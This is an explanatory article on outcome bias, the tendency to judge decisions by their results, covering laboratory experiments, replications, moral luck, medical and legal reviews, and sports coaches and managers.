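# Outcome bias and "resulting": judging decisions by their results

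## What is outcome bias, and how well is it established?

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the same decision as better when it turns out well and worse when it turns out badly. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) is the classic demonstration. Poker players use the word "resulting" for the closely related tendency to infer the quality of a decision from the quality of its outcome. Annie Duke, a former professional poker player, popularized the term in 2018.

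The idea depends on separating the quality of a decision from its result, which people often confuse in everyday speech. Decision quality is how good a choice was given the options, information and probabilities available at the time. The result is what happened afterwards, which depends partly on chance. Someone who pays $10 for an even chance of winning $100 has made a good purchase, because its expected value (the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability) is $50. Half the people who make that purchase will still lose their $10. The decision theorist Ward Edwards wrote in 1984, "A decision is therefore a bet", and argued that a bet should be judged by its stakes and odds. Edwards called this elementary, and among decision analysts it is. Baron and Hershey wanted to know whether other people judge decisions this way.

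Outcome bias is easy to confuse with hindsight bias, which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975. In hindsight bias, people who know how something turned out overestimate how likely it had seemed beforehand. This can indirectly lower their opinion of a decision. If a patient dies, for example, they may think the danger was more obvious than it was and blame the surgeon for ignoring it. Outcome bias is the direct effect of the outcome on how people judge the decision, and it remains when they know the probability. A person can accept, even after the patient dies, that the risk of death was 8%, and still think less of the surgeon because of the death.

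Testing for outcome bias takes some care, because considering the result is often sensible. The person judging a decision usually lacks some of what the decision maker knew, which Baron and Hershey call actor information. A bad result is then a clue to what the decision maker knew or overlooked, which is why a space shuttle accident reasonably prompts an inquiry (the next section discusses this defence of judging by results). An experiment therefore can't establish bias just by showing that people use outcomes. The judge must know everything relevant that the decision maker knew, including the probabilities, and the result must be the only extra information. The judge can then learn nothing more about the choice from the result, so any effect it has on the rating is a bias.

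### The 1988 experiments

In Experiment 1, Baron and Hershey asked 20 undergraduates to judge the quality of the thinking behind 15 medical decisions, on a scale from -3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable). In one case, a physician decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Baron and Hershey chose the 8% figure after pilot work because it made the decision look difficult. The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and -0.05 when the patient died.

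Across seven matched pairs of cases, students rated the successful version 0.70 higher on average. But in 46% of the comparisons, a student gave both versions the same rating, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer. One pair, about a physician who orders a worthless test, showed no gap in the expected direction.

The students may have been blaming the physician for clumsy surgery, or may have suspected that the physician knew something they did not. When the patient made the choice, the bias shrank from 0.80 to 0.48 but did not disappear. Experiment 4 tested these explanations more directly. Its 29 students read that hospital staff carried out the operation, that the physician did not choose which staff did so, and that no further relevant information existed. They also predicted the physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100, imagining that prospective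 patients would use the figure to choose a doctor. Physicians whose patients did well were rated 3.41 points higher. The gap was small, but Baron and Hershey included only students who said that the outcome should not affect their competence ratings.

In Experiment 3, forty students rated monetary choices instead of medical ones. The gambles were settled by a fair roulette wheel, so nobody could know more than the stated odds. In one case, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from -30 to 30, the students rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on average if he won and -6.5 if he lost. Their ratings also depended on how the option he rejected would have turned out. When he took the certain $200, they rated the choice 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. Across all the gambles, the outcome of the rejected option affected ratings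 about half as much as the outcome received.

In all of these experiments, each student saw versions of a case with both good and bad outcomes, which might have suggested to them that the outcome was supposed to matter. In Experiment 5, each participant read only one version. The 111 participants were members of Baron's class on thinking and decision-making. Each read about another student who chose between two decks of cards on behalf of them both. A red card won $20 each and a black card won nothing. The ordinary deck held 26 red and 26 black cards, while the mystery deck held an unknown mixture. In two of the four versions, the student drew from the mystery deck first, put the card back, and switched to the ordinary deck. The student either won both times or lost both times.

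Switching was the better move after a loss. If every mixture in the mystery deck is equally likely at the start, the chance of red on the first draw is one half, the same as for the ordinary deck. Drawing a black card lowers the estimate for the next draw to one third, and drawing a red card raises it to two thirds. Switching to the ordinary deck therefore raised the losing student's chance from one third to one half and lowered the winning student's from two thirds to one half. Other starting assumptions change the exact fractions, but switching still helps after a loss and hurts after a win, as long as those assumptions favour neither colour and leave the mixture uncertain.

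The participants did the opposite. They stated how much money they would want, or would pay, to let the student make two further choices for them. Of the 29 who read about the winner, 13 became more willing and 1 less. Of the 29 who read about the loser, 3 became more willing and 12 less. Many participants, especially those who read about a loss, criticised the student for picking an unknown deck, though the winner had done the same. About half the participants did not change their willingness, so here too the bias is an average tendency that many people do not show.

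### Why it might happen

Baron and Hershey proposed three causes of outcome bias and tested one of them, that a result draws attention to the arguments that fit it. For example, a death on the operating table makes the risk of death a more salient argument against surgery. In Experiment 2, 41 students rated both the decisions and the importance of the reasons for and against them. When a physician had chosen surgery, a good result raised the weight of the reasons in favour relative to those against. It did not when the patient had chosen or when the decision concerned a diagnostic test, although outcome bias appeared in every group. With gambles, there was an effect for money won or lost but none for the outcome forgone. The salience of arguments can therefore explain at most part of the bias.

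A second proposal is that people overextend a good rule of thumb. Bad results often come from bad decisions, so people learn to infer a bad decision from a bad result, and they keep doing so where the inference no longer holds. This is perhaps the most natural explanation, but none of the five experiments isolates it. The support consists of written comments from participants who defended counting the outcome, some of whom appealed to this rule.

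The third is a belief that luck is a personal trait, like height or skill. One participant wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". Someone who believes this has a reason to prefer the lucky physician next time. Again, the evidence is a handful of remarks, and Baron and Hershey say they did not test the idea. They also suggest that participants may not have believed the statement that they had all the facts. That might explain some of the medical results, but it is harder to apply to a roulette wheel.

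### Replication with larger samples

Twenty students is a tiny sample, and the size of the effect in the best-known case remained uncertain for 35 years. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online, after registering their hypotheses and analyses in advance. Each person saw one version, in which either the physician or the patient made the decision and the operation either succeeded or failed. Ratings of the decision differed between success and failure by 1.10 standard deviations (Cohen's d) when the physician decided and by 0.77 when the patient did. By the usual conventions in psychology, the first effect is large and the second is just short of large.

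The original figures for the same cases were 0.53 and 0.21, but they are only loosely comparable because the 1988 students rated both versions and many gave both the same rating. The replication may also have slightly inflated the effect by asking participants whether the operation had succeeded before they rated anything, which drew their attention to the result. It tested only one scenario, and 48 people objected on ethical grounds, nearly all because the physician had made a choice that belonged to the patient. More of them raised this objection after a failure (29) than after a success (16).

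Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a still larger test in *Twin-2K-500*, giving the bypass case to 2,058 American adults as part of a long survey. In their version, the operation that succeeded carried an 8% risk of death and the one that failed carried only 2%, so the second decision was clearly the better one on the facts available beforehand. Participants still rated the first decision higher, at 1.66 versus 0.88. When the same people answered again weeks later, the results were similar (1.64 and 1.04).

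| Bypass decision, scale from -3 to 3 | People | After success | After failure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey, physician decides | 20 | 0.85 | -0.05 | 0.90 |
| Baron and Hershey, patient decides | 20 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, physician decides | 345 | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, patient decides | 347 | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Toubia and colleagues, physician decides, unequal risks | 2,058 | 1.66 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

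In both newer studies, the average rating after a failure was still above zero. When the patient died, most people became less sure that the operation had been right, but they did not condemn it. They also disagreed more, and in the replication the spread of ratings for the physician was nearly twice as wide after failure as after success.

The bias also occurs when the decision cannot have caused the result. In *Prospective Outcome Bias* (2020), Lewis and Simmons asked 403 people to imagine a raffle with 100 tickets and a $200 prize. Some held tickets 1 to 60 and others held 1 to 30, and both groups bought ten more for $10. The extra tickets added $20 of expected value in either case. Ticket 50 won, so the first group would have won without the purchase and the second group lost despite it. Participants rated the purchase more highly when they won.

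Lewis and Simmons argue that people anticipate this feeling and let it shape their choices. In their model, the amount a person will pay for a better chance is (1 - w) × ΔE + w × E, where ΔE is the expected value that the purchase adds, E is the total expected value afterwards, and w is the weight on how things will probably end. With a $10 prize and a w of 0.2, moving from an 80% to a 90% chance is worth $2.60, and moving from 10% to 20% is worth only $1.20, although each step adds $1 of expected value. In their later experiments, people were more willing to pay for an improvement when success was already likely, as the model predicts.

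Professionals also show outcome bias. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (2025), 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners in the Netherlands scored diagnostic decisions in written cases whose versions differed only in the final sentence. They gave an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did not, where 5 or less meant insufficient. However, the diagnoses were ambiguous, so hindsight bias may have contributed, because a supervisor who learns how the case ended may feel that the right answer was obvious all along.

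### Do people break their own standard?

The 1988 paper is also well known for claiming that people judge by results while believing that they should not. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in Experiment 1 whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but all seven still showed the bias. Four of the eight also thought they had ignored the outcome in their ratings, and all four were wrong. Most students in Experiment 4 also said that outcomes should not count.

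The replication found something quite different. When Aiyer and colleagues asked participants whether they should take the outcome into account, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), the average answer was above 4 in every condition. Only 44 people, about 6%, answered on the "not" side. They still rated successes higher than failures, by 0.64 standard deviations, but with so few people the plausible range is 0.21 to 1.08. The paper's limitations section mistakenly describes these 44 as the people who thought outcomes were important.

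There is still some evidence for the old claim in that small minority, but not much. The claim fails for most participants in 2023, who were not being inconsistent, because they applied a standard they openly endorsed. Their ratings still count as biased by the definition above, since the death gave them no new information about the choice, but they disagree with decision theorists about what a good decision is.

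The 2023 answers also call for caution. Participants gave them after rating the decision, and someone who has just marked a physician down for a death has a motive to say that deaths should count. The answers also varied with the result, averaging 4.44 after success and 4.20 after failure, which is odd if participants were stating a general principle. And some people may have taken "take the outcome into account" to mean weighing the possible outcomes in advance, which everyone agrees is right. The gap in ratings is well established, but it is much less certain how many people would disown it on reflection.

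Aiyer and colleagues also used these extra questions to look for causes of the gap. Neither the importance people attached to outcomes nor the responsibility they assigned to the decision maker explained it. Beliefs about what most others would have done accounted for about 15% of it. That analysis was exploratory, and the causal order is doubtful because a person who thinks well of a decision will probably also suppose that others would make it.

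### Reward for success or penalty for failure?

Neither the original bypass experiment nor its replication included people who rated the decision without knowing the outcome. The gap between 0.85 and -0.05 could therefore mean that the good outcome raised ratings, that the bad one lowered them, or both. *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context* (Damnjanović, Ilić and colleagues, 2019) reports a University of Belgrade study that included this baseline. Forty-six parents of young children rated, from 1 to 7, other parents' decisions to go against an authority's advice on vaccination, car sickness, starting school and sport. The average rating was 2.58 with a bad outcome, 3.44 with no outcome given and 4.19 with a good outcome.

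On those averages the two effects are nearly equal, but their relative size varies between dilemmas. For car sickness and school, only the bad outcome reliably changed ratings. For sport, both outcomes did, and the good one changed them about twice as much. Refusing a vaccine was rated so low to begin with that a bad outcome could barely lower the rating, while a good outcome raised it slightly. Whether failure hurts a reputation more than success helps it therefore depends on what people thought of the choice beforehand. The parents also showed less bias on the more serious decisions, contrary to the researchers' prediction. That finding needs a larger test, because the study had only 46 participants and one dilemma of each kind.

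### Can people learn to avoid it?

Knowing about the bias does not remove it. Students in the 1988 study who said outcomes should not affect their judgments still showed the bias. Baron and Hershey suggested reviewing a bad result from the decision maker's point of view at the time, but they did not test whether this helps.

Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tested two remedies in *Overcoming the outcome bias*, using five experiments that set intentions against results. Participants judged a person who acted fairly but got a bad result, a person who acted selfishly but got a good one, or both side by side. The researchers expected the comparison to help participants notice intentions, but those who compared the two gave outcomes more weight than those who judged one person alone. The same happened when participants recommended how to divide funds between investment managers. Drawing attention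 to intentions before participants learned the results did help those judging side by side. Fair intentions differ from sound reasoning about risk, so applying these findings to the bypass case is an inference. Francesca Gino, one of the four co-authors, later faced allegations of data fabrication over other papers; the other three state that Sezer and Zhang collected and analysed all the data for this one.

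More recent work is about biases in general. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) gathered 54 randomised trials of training for students and found a small average benefit of 0.26 standard deviations. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of methodological bias, and it is still unclear whether the training carries over to decisions outside the classroom. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (Bishop et al., 2026) reports more encouraging results from a field experiment with 397 undergraduates. A suitably designed philosophy course reduced four errors by more than 0.8 standard deviations, with gains lasting at least 16 months: honouring sunk costs, inferring causes from correlations, ignoring regression to the mean and overlooking opportunity costs. Outcome bias was not among them,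 and the best direct evidence on reducing it is still the 2016 finding about the order in which people learn things.

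## When is it reasonable to judge a decision by its result?

People often know how a decision turned out but not how carefully it was made. A patient, for example, knows whether an operation worked but not how well the surgeon weighed the risks. Careful decisions succeed more often than careless ones, so the result is some evidence of how careful the decision was. This argument, the inference defence of judging by results, applies only when the judge lacks some of the information the decision-maker had.

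Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, can be used to calculate how strongly a result indicates whether a decision was careful. Suppose that half of all decisions are careful, and that careful decisions succeed 80% of the time and careless ones 60%. Out of 200 decisions, 80 of the 100 careful ones succeed and so do 60 of the 100 careless ones. Careful decisions therefore account for 80 of the 140 successes and 20 of the 60 failures, so one success raises the probability that a decision was careful from 50% to 57%, and one failure lowers it to 33%.

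A long record is much stronger evidence than a single result. Suppose a person is either always careful, with an 80% chance of success on each decision, or always careless, with a 60% chance, and that luck in one decision does not affect the next. Each success multiplies the odds that the person is careful by 4/3 (80% divided by 60%), and each failure halves them (20% divided by 40%). Sixteen successes in 20 attempts multiply the odds by (4/3)^16 × (1/2)^4, or about 6.2, which raises the probability that the person is careful from 50% to 86%. Twelve successes in 20, the average for a careless person, lower it from 50% to 11%.

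If the judge already knows how the decision was made, the result should not change the judgment. In this example, one careful decision in five fails, but it was still careful. A judge who knows only partly how the decision was made should give the result some weight. Someone who has read the surgeon's notes and is 90% sure that the decision was careful should still be 82% sure after a failure.

### Hershey and Baron against Lipshitz

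A study does not show outcome bias if participants could reasonably have treated the result as a clue to the quality of the decision. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, criticised studies that had not ruled this out. They wrote that where the decision maker has, or should have, more information than the judge, "outcome can be a valid, albeit imperfect, indicator of ...".

In an early study, *Either a medal or a corporal* (Lipshitz, 1989), Israeli officers evaluated a fellow officer's decision. Success or failure strongly affected their ratings when the decision was inappropriate but made little difference when it was appropriate. However, the supposedly appropriate choice meant disobeying orders, so it is unclear which decision the officers thought was right. An officer in the field also usually knows things that a reader of a written case does not, which is the situation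 Hershey and Baron had in mind.

Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that Hershey and Baron's criticism rests on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent. The ordinary fallacy is to reason that because rain makes the street wet, a wet street means it rained. A probabilistic version would be to reason that because good decisions usually turn out well, a decision that turned out well was probably good. That conclusion does not follow. If only 10% of decisions in the example above are careful, a success raises the probability that the decision was careful to just 13%. But Hershey and Baron need only the weaker claim that a success makes it more likely that the decision was careful, which is true whenever careful decisions succeed more often than careless ones.

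The charge could also concern their view of the participants. It would be a fallacy to argue that because reasonable people use outcomes and these participants used outcomes, the participants were probably reasonable. But the criticism holds on this reading too, because a critic can point out that a study failed to rule out a reasonable explanation without claiming that the explanation is correct.

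Lipshitz argued more convincingly that researchers can study judgment by outcomes whether or not it is a bias. An officer whose career depends on results needs to know how superiors will react to them, even if the reaction is irrational. In *Hindsight wisdom outcome knowledge and the evaluation of decisions*, Lipshitz and Barak (1995) had Israeli officers evaluate six versions of two military cases. Success or failure changed the officers' opinions of how the decision maker had reached the decision and how far he had caused the result, and failure had the larger effect. Where success is common, the inference defence predicts this difference, because a rare failure is more informative than a success. But simple dislike of failure would produce the same pattern.

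### Rewarding results to encourage care

Even a result that provides no new evidence can be a sensible basis for pay or punishment, because the prospect of either affects how people behave. Suppose an employer cannot see whether a worker takes care, and taking care costs the worker $10 in time and trouble. If care raises the chance of success from 60% to 80%, then with a bonus for success, taking care raises the worker's expected pay by a fifth of the bonus. The bonus must therefore be at least $50 to make care worthwhile.

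Once the bonus is large enough, the employer can be confident that the worker took care and that any failure was bad luck. The employer must still withhold the bonus after a failure, because a worker who expected to receive it anyway would have no reason to be careful. The incentive defence therefore justifies penalising people for bad luck, which the inference defence does not. *Don't punish yourself for bad luck* explains that this is expensive for the employer, because a worker with an uncertain income needs a higher average wage than one with a fixed income.

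Baron and Hershey accept a similar argument about punishment. They write that it generally makes sense to punish people more for worse consequences, because it is hard to find out what someone knew and the severity of the harm is a clue to how negligent they were. They add that such a general rule might set a clearer precedent even when everyone knows what the person knew. They therefore asked their participants about the quality of the thinking, not about responsibility or blame.

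The incentive defence works only if the result still depends on the person's effort. *Washed Out by the Crowd?* (2026) models an analyst whose report goes through a series of reviewers. If the reviewers make the final report equally accurate whether or not the analyst worked hard, rewarding accuracy no longer rewards the analyst's effort. Suppose careful first reports are right 80% of the time and careless ones 60%, and reviewers leave correct reports alone and fix 90% of wrong ones. The final report is then right 98% of the time after careful work and 96% after careless work. If careful work costs the analyst $10 of effort, the bonus for an accurate report must rise from $50 without reviewers to $500 with them. A bonus paid when the final report agrees with the first one would need to be only about $56, but this depends on reviewers usually keeping correct reports and rejecting wrong ones.

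When an employer can observe effort directly, it makes more sense to reward the effort rather than the result. In an experiment reported in *Understanding outcome bias* (Brownback and Kuhn, 2019), participants could see others' effort perfectly, but luck still affected how they judged them, which weakened the incentive to work hard. Letting participants avoid information about luck did not help, because they did not avoid it. Handing the judgment to independent third parties did not help either. There was no hidden effort to infer, so the inference defence cannot explain these results.

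Rewards for results can even encourage the worse choice. The economist Moritz Loewenfeld studies choices between two lotteries in which the better lottery usually pays less. In a simple example, one ticket is drawn at random from ten numbered 1 to 10. Option A pays the number on the ticket in dollars. Option B pays $11 on ticket 1 and a dollar less than option A on every other ticket. Option B is better because it offers the same prizes, except that the top prize is $11 instead of $10. But it pays less than option A on nine of the ten tickets, so someone who expects a bonus only when their choice beats the alternative should choose A.

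### Moral luck

Many people think that a bad result makes someone more blameworthy even when it is not evidence of anything and no incentive is at stake. The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams discussed this problem under the name "moral luck" in a pair of papers in 1976. In one of Nagel's examples, a drunk driver swerves onto the pavement. The driver commits a relatively minor offence if the pavement is empty, but kills someone if a pedestrian is there. The driver is equally reckless in both cases and does not control where the pedestrian is. Most people believe that nobody deserves blame for what they cannot control, which is difficult to reconcile with their tendency to blame the driver more when someone dies.

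Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which a bystander does not feel, and we would think less of him if he felt nothing. Williams also imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family to pursue his art. In Williams's view, only success could justify that choice, and the painter cannot know beforehand whether he will succeed. Failing as an artist would show that he was wrong to go, but an injury on the way to Tahiti would not. The painter example challenges decision analysts more directly than Nagel's example does, because Williams thought a result could help determine whether a choice was justified.

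A common reply is that the two reckless drivers are equally blameworthy. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argues that the driver who kills is responsible for more things, including a death, but is not more to blame. Other philosophers think we blame that driver more because, in ordinary life, a fatal crash is some evidence of worse driving. That may explain the intuition, but it cannot justify blaming one driver more when we know that both drove equally badly. Others accept that luck affects how much blame a person deserves. The main disagreement is over whether blaming someone means judging only their choice or also what they did to someone else.

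*No Luck for Moral Luck* (Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery, 2019) tested how widespread the intuition is. When participants compared a lucky and an unlucky person side by side, the great majority said both were equally blameworthy and had acted equally wrongly. Recommended punishments depended more on the outcome. When each participant saw only one case, the outcome affected judgments of wrongness, blame and punishment, largely because people who read about harm thought it had been more probable. Much of the effect on blame therefore resembles hindsight bias.

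These findings seem to conflict with those of Sezer and colleagues, whose participants gave outcomes more weight when comparing two people. But the two people also differed in their intentions. In Kneer and Machery's cases, only luck differed, which probably made it easier to see that luck was irrelevant. Their results support the view that most people, on reflection, do not think luck affects blame, although a survey cannot show whether those people are right.

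### Medical reviewers

Doctors who judge whether a colleague's care was reasonable often know that the patient did badly. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They divided the versions at random into two sets, and each reviewer saw one set without knowing the purpose of the study. The reviewers rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

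Changing the injury from temporary to permanent reduced the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing it from permanent to temporary raised the share by 28 points. Reviewers were significantly harsher about the permanent version in 15 of the 21 pairs. Every reviewer knew that the patient had suffered some harm, so the experiment measured the effect of a worse injury, not the effect of failure compared with success.

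The experiment isolates the effect of learning about the injury, because nothing else in the case changed. It does not separate outcome bias from hindsight bias, since reviewers may have thought a permanent injury was more foreseeable. It may also have been reasonable for reviewers to infer something about the care from the injury, because a short case summary leaves out a lot and a permanent injury could be a sign, for example, that the anaesthetist reacted slowly.

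In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) measured outcome and hindsight bias in 191 Dutch emergency physicians and general practitioners. Each physician read four cases with a bad outcome, a good outcome or no outcome, assigned at random. They judged whether the care was adequate and estimated the probability of a bad outcome.

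| Case | Rated care adequate (bad / no / good outcome) | Estimated chance of a bad outcome (bad / no / good outcome) |
|---|---|---|
| Headache | No significant difference | 8% / 7% / 7% |
| Abdominal pain | 44% / 84% / 88% | 32% / 15% / 20% |
| Trauma | 9% / 31% / 43% | 44% / 32% / 32% |
| Chest pain | 5% / 8% / 24% | 62% / 49% / 38% |

In the abdominal pain case, a bad outcome halved the share of physicians who thought the care was adequate, while a good outcome made almost no difference. The chest pain case shows the opposite pattern, because so few physicians approved of the care to begin with that a bad outcome could hardly lower the figure. Physicians who knew that a bad outcome had occurred also thought it had been more likely, so hindsight bias probably explains some of the difference in ratings. The headache case, in which the researchers had classified the care as excellent, was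 an exception, and Plaum and colleagues suggest that outcome bias may be weaker when care is clearly good. More experienced physicians were no less affected by the outcome.

Plaum and colleagues recommend that hospitals review cases whatever their outcome. This would catch poor care that happened to end well, which hospitals miss if they investigate only bad results. It would not stop reviewers from being harsher after a death.

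### Juries and negligence

Negligence law treats Nagel's two drivers differently. A person who sues for negligence in the United States must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused them damage. Courts are supposed to judge the breach by what the defendant knew or should have known beforehand. But a reckless driver who hits nobody owes no compensation, because there is no damage to compensate.

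These rules are consistent because compensation depends on the loss and fault depends on the conduct. They can also give people a reason to take the right amount of care. If careless driving has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm, careless drivers pay $10,000 on average, even though 99 out of 100 pay nothing. The rules are difficult to apply because a jury always judges the conduct after the harm has happened.

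Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how much difference this makes. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a 30-minute recording, with slides, about a city deciding whether to employ a drawbridge operator in winter to keep ice and debris from collecting under the bridge and causing a flood. The operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cause $1 million of damage. Under a widely used test from Judge Learned Hand, failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. The city therefore needed an operator only if the annual chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

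One group acted as planners before the winter, and 24% of them decided to hire the operator. Another group heard nearly identical evidence as jurors, after the city had decided against hiring the operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. 57.7% of the jurors found the city liable. The Jury Expert describes a similar experiment about a railway, by Reid Hastie and colleagues in 1999. 33% of participants would have stopped the trains beforehand, but 67% found the company negligent after a crash and toxic spill.

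The drawbridge study is mainly a test of hindsight bias, because the verdict was supposed to depend on participants' estimate of the probability. Jurors gave higher estimates than planners, but the average estimates were similar among planners who favoured hiring the operator (15.9%) and jurors who found the city liable (17.8%). Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that some jurors may have decided on liability first and then chosen a number to fit. If so, part of the gap between jurors and planners may be outcome bias. A trial also focuses more on blame than a planning meeting does, which could have affected the results.

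Some of the increase may be reasonable. Suppose a juror thinks the annual chance of a flood is equally likely to be 5% or 15%. After a flood in the first winter, 15% is three times as likely as 5%, and the juror's average estimate rises from 10% to 12.5%. It is sensible to revise the estimate for the river, but the revision should not count against a city that could not have known about the flood when it decided.

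An accident might count against the city if the city knew more about the danger than the jury does. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, argues that jurors can reasonably use an accident as evidence of what a defendant knew, if the defendant was in a position to know the danger and may now be unable or unwilling to say what they knew. Both conditions are common in court, so experiments that do not allow for them may exaggerate how irrational jurors are. Sanchirico found that legal scholars often cited Baron and Hershey's 1988 paper as evidence of bias without mentioning that it also defends this use of outcomes. The bias remains, but it is hard to say how much of the gap between planners' and jurors' judgments a court should try to correct.

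Kamin and Rachlinski also tested a remedy. In a third group, the judge warned jurors about hindsight and told them to think of ways events could have turned out differently. The instructions had almost no effect, and 56% still found the city liable. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. The researchers note that similar techniques worked better in studies where people had to write down reasons for other outcomes, and they suggest verdict forms that require this. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, is more optimistic about jury instructions and describes one as a promising way to reduce hindsight bias.

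Another proposal is to split the trial so that jurors decide whether the conduct was negligent before they hear about the outcome. This would address both biases, but jurors would usually guess that an accident had happened, since otherwise there would be no trial. Rachlinski has also advocated setting the standard of care in advance. A court could then ask whether the city had followed a safety rule written before the flood, and jurors would not have to estimate how likely the flood had seemed beforehand.

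## Do results mislead coaches and managers, and what do Annie Duke and Julia Galef advise?

Clubs and companies judge coaches and managers largely by results, and coaches judge their players the same way. It is hard to show from real decisions that they give results too much weight, because they usually know things about the performance that researchers do not. Researchers have therefore looked for almost identical performances that ended differently by chance, such as basketball games won or lost by one point. A coach may notice many things that are missing from the researchers' data, but one-point losses should not contain much more bad play, on average, than one-point wins. This weakens the inference defence (that a result is evidence of what the judge could not see), because such a close result is little evidence of how well the team played.

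### Narrow losses and lucky goals

Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, compared how NBA basketball coaches responded to close wins and close losses. According to Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, a co-author's account, coaches in more than 20,000 games were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. Yet teams that lost by one point and teams that won by one point had nearly the same record over the five games before and the five games after. Brigham Young University's *"Moral victories" might spare you from losing again* reports a larger gap, with coaches making changes after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses. It also gives a model-based estimate that hasty changes cause each team about one extra loss a season.

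Coaches also reacted to their opponents' free throws, unguarded shots that a coach can do little about. When opponents made 80% of them instead of 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up. The effect is small but hard to justify, since betting markets could not predict which team would be luckier at the free-throw line.

Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, confirmed the NBA result and found the same pattern in women's professional basketball, college basketball and American football, although it had weakened over time in some cases. These findings don't explain why coaches make the changes. A coach may know that a one-point loss was bad luck and still change the line-up to satisfy the owner or the fans. Part of the error may also be that coaches change too little after narrow wins.

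Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, studied football (soccer) shots that hit the post or crossbar. In The Conversation, they report that 2,387 of these shots went in and 10,679 bounced away. They matched goals with misses from within 45 centimetres of the same spot and found no visible difference in the players' skill or performance. Journalists still gave the scorers much higher ratings, and coaches gave them more playing time in the next match, but the scorers did not go on to play better. According to the University of Technology Sydney (2019), a lucky goal helped the scorer most when it was critical to the match and the player was not yet established. Coaches have more to learn about new players, but whether a shot goes in off the post should be weak evidence about any player.

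McKinley and Muller, in *Coaches Reward Goalscorers. But Should They?*, measured a similar effect in the top American league. Among players who had a chance with at least a 30% probability of producing a goal, those who scored played an average of 67 minutes in the next game and those who missed played 61, although both groups then performed about equally well. The groups were less closely matched than Gauriot and Page's, because the scorers had slightly better chances to begin with.

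Reporters also give players credit for penalty shootouts they took no part in. A shootout settles a drawn match after play has ended, and research suggests that its result is unrelated to how well the teams played. *Outcome Bias in Subjective Ratings of Performance* (Kausel, Rodríguez and Ventura, 2019) examined the ratings that reporters gave 1,157 players in 43 games. Players whose team won the shootout received higher ratings, and this held among players who took no part in it. The reporters may have believed that the winners had played better, or used the ratings partly to record who won.

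The benefit of a lucky goal may also depend on who scores it. Woo-Mora and Kamel (2026), in *Skin Tone Penalties*, used data on more than 76,000 shots to compare shots that barely went in with shots that barely missed. Scoring raised a player's match rating by 0.57 standard deviations on average, but by 0.81 for light-skinned players and 0.45 for dark-skinned players. An algorithm produced these ratings and may count goals by design, so the average increase is not purely a measure of human bias, but journalists' ratings showed a similar difference by skin tone.

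*When and Why Do Supervisors' Evaluations Overweight Subordinates' Performance Outcomes?* (Ferguson, 2025) provides the best evidence on coaches' own assessments of players. After narrow losses, coaches in professional football sharply lowered their players' ratings, and player turnover tripled. The bias was stronger when coaches relied on less complete measures of performance, which fits the idea that people overextend a sensible habit of using results to fill gaps in what they know. It also fits the experiments in *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments* (Hong and Henrich, 2026), in which people attributed too much of a success or failure to skill and effort.

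### Sacking the manager

Coaches can lose their jobs because of bad luck. Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues (2024), in *Outcome Bias Under Pressure*, studied 149 dismissals in Europe's five main football leagues. They measured luck by counting how many regular starters each team's opponents had lost to injury over the season and comparing the total with the median team's. One standard deviation more luck cut the risk of dismissal by 0.28 percentage points per match, or 28% of the average risk. The effect came almost entirely from bad luck, and it was stronger when a team had fallen further below its previous season's position.

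That estimate is hard to interpret because it compares coaches with the same percentage of wins. A board that looked only at wins would treat those coaches alike, while a board that allowed for luck would think less of the luckier one, who needed more help to win as often. The boards instead thought more of the luckier coach. The researchers counted draws as losses, so luck may have influenced boards through draws or the margin of defeat. Without any adjustments, the effect is about 22%, which is easier to interpret as outcome bias.

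Van Ours (2025), in *For What It's Worth*, compared results with expected goals, an estimate of how many goals an average team would have scored from the same chances. In all five leagues studied, clubs were more likely to replace a manager who had won few points in the last three matches. Expected goals in those matches, a measure of how well the team played, made a clear difference only in Germany. But the model also included how far the team had fallen short of bookmakers' predictions over the season. Bookmakers consider quality of play, so that measure may already capture some of its influence.

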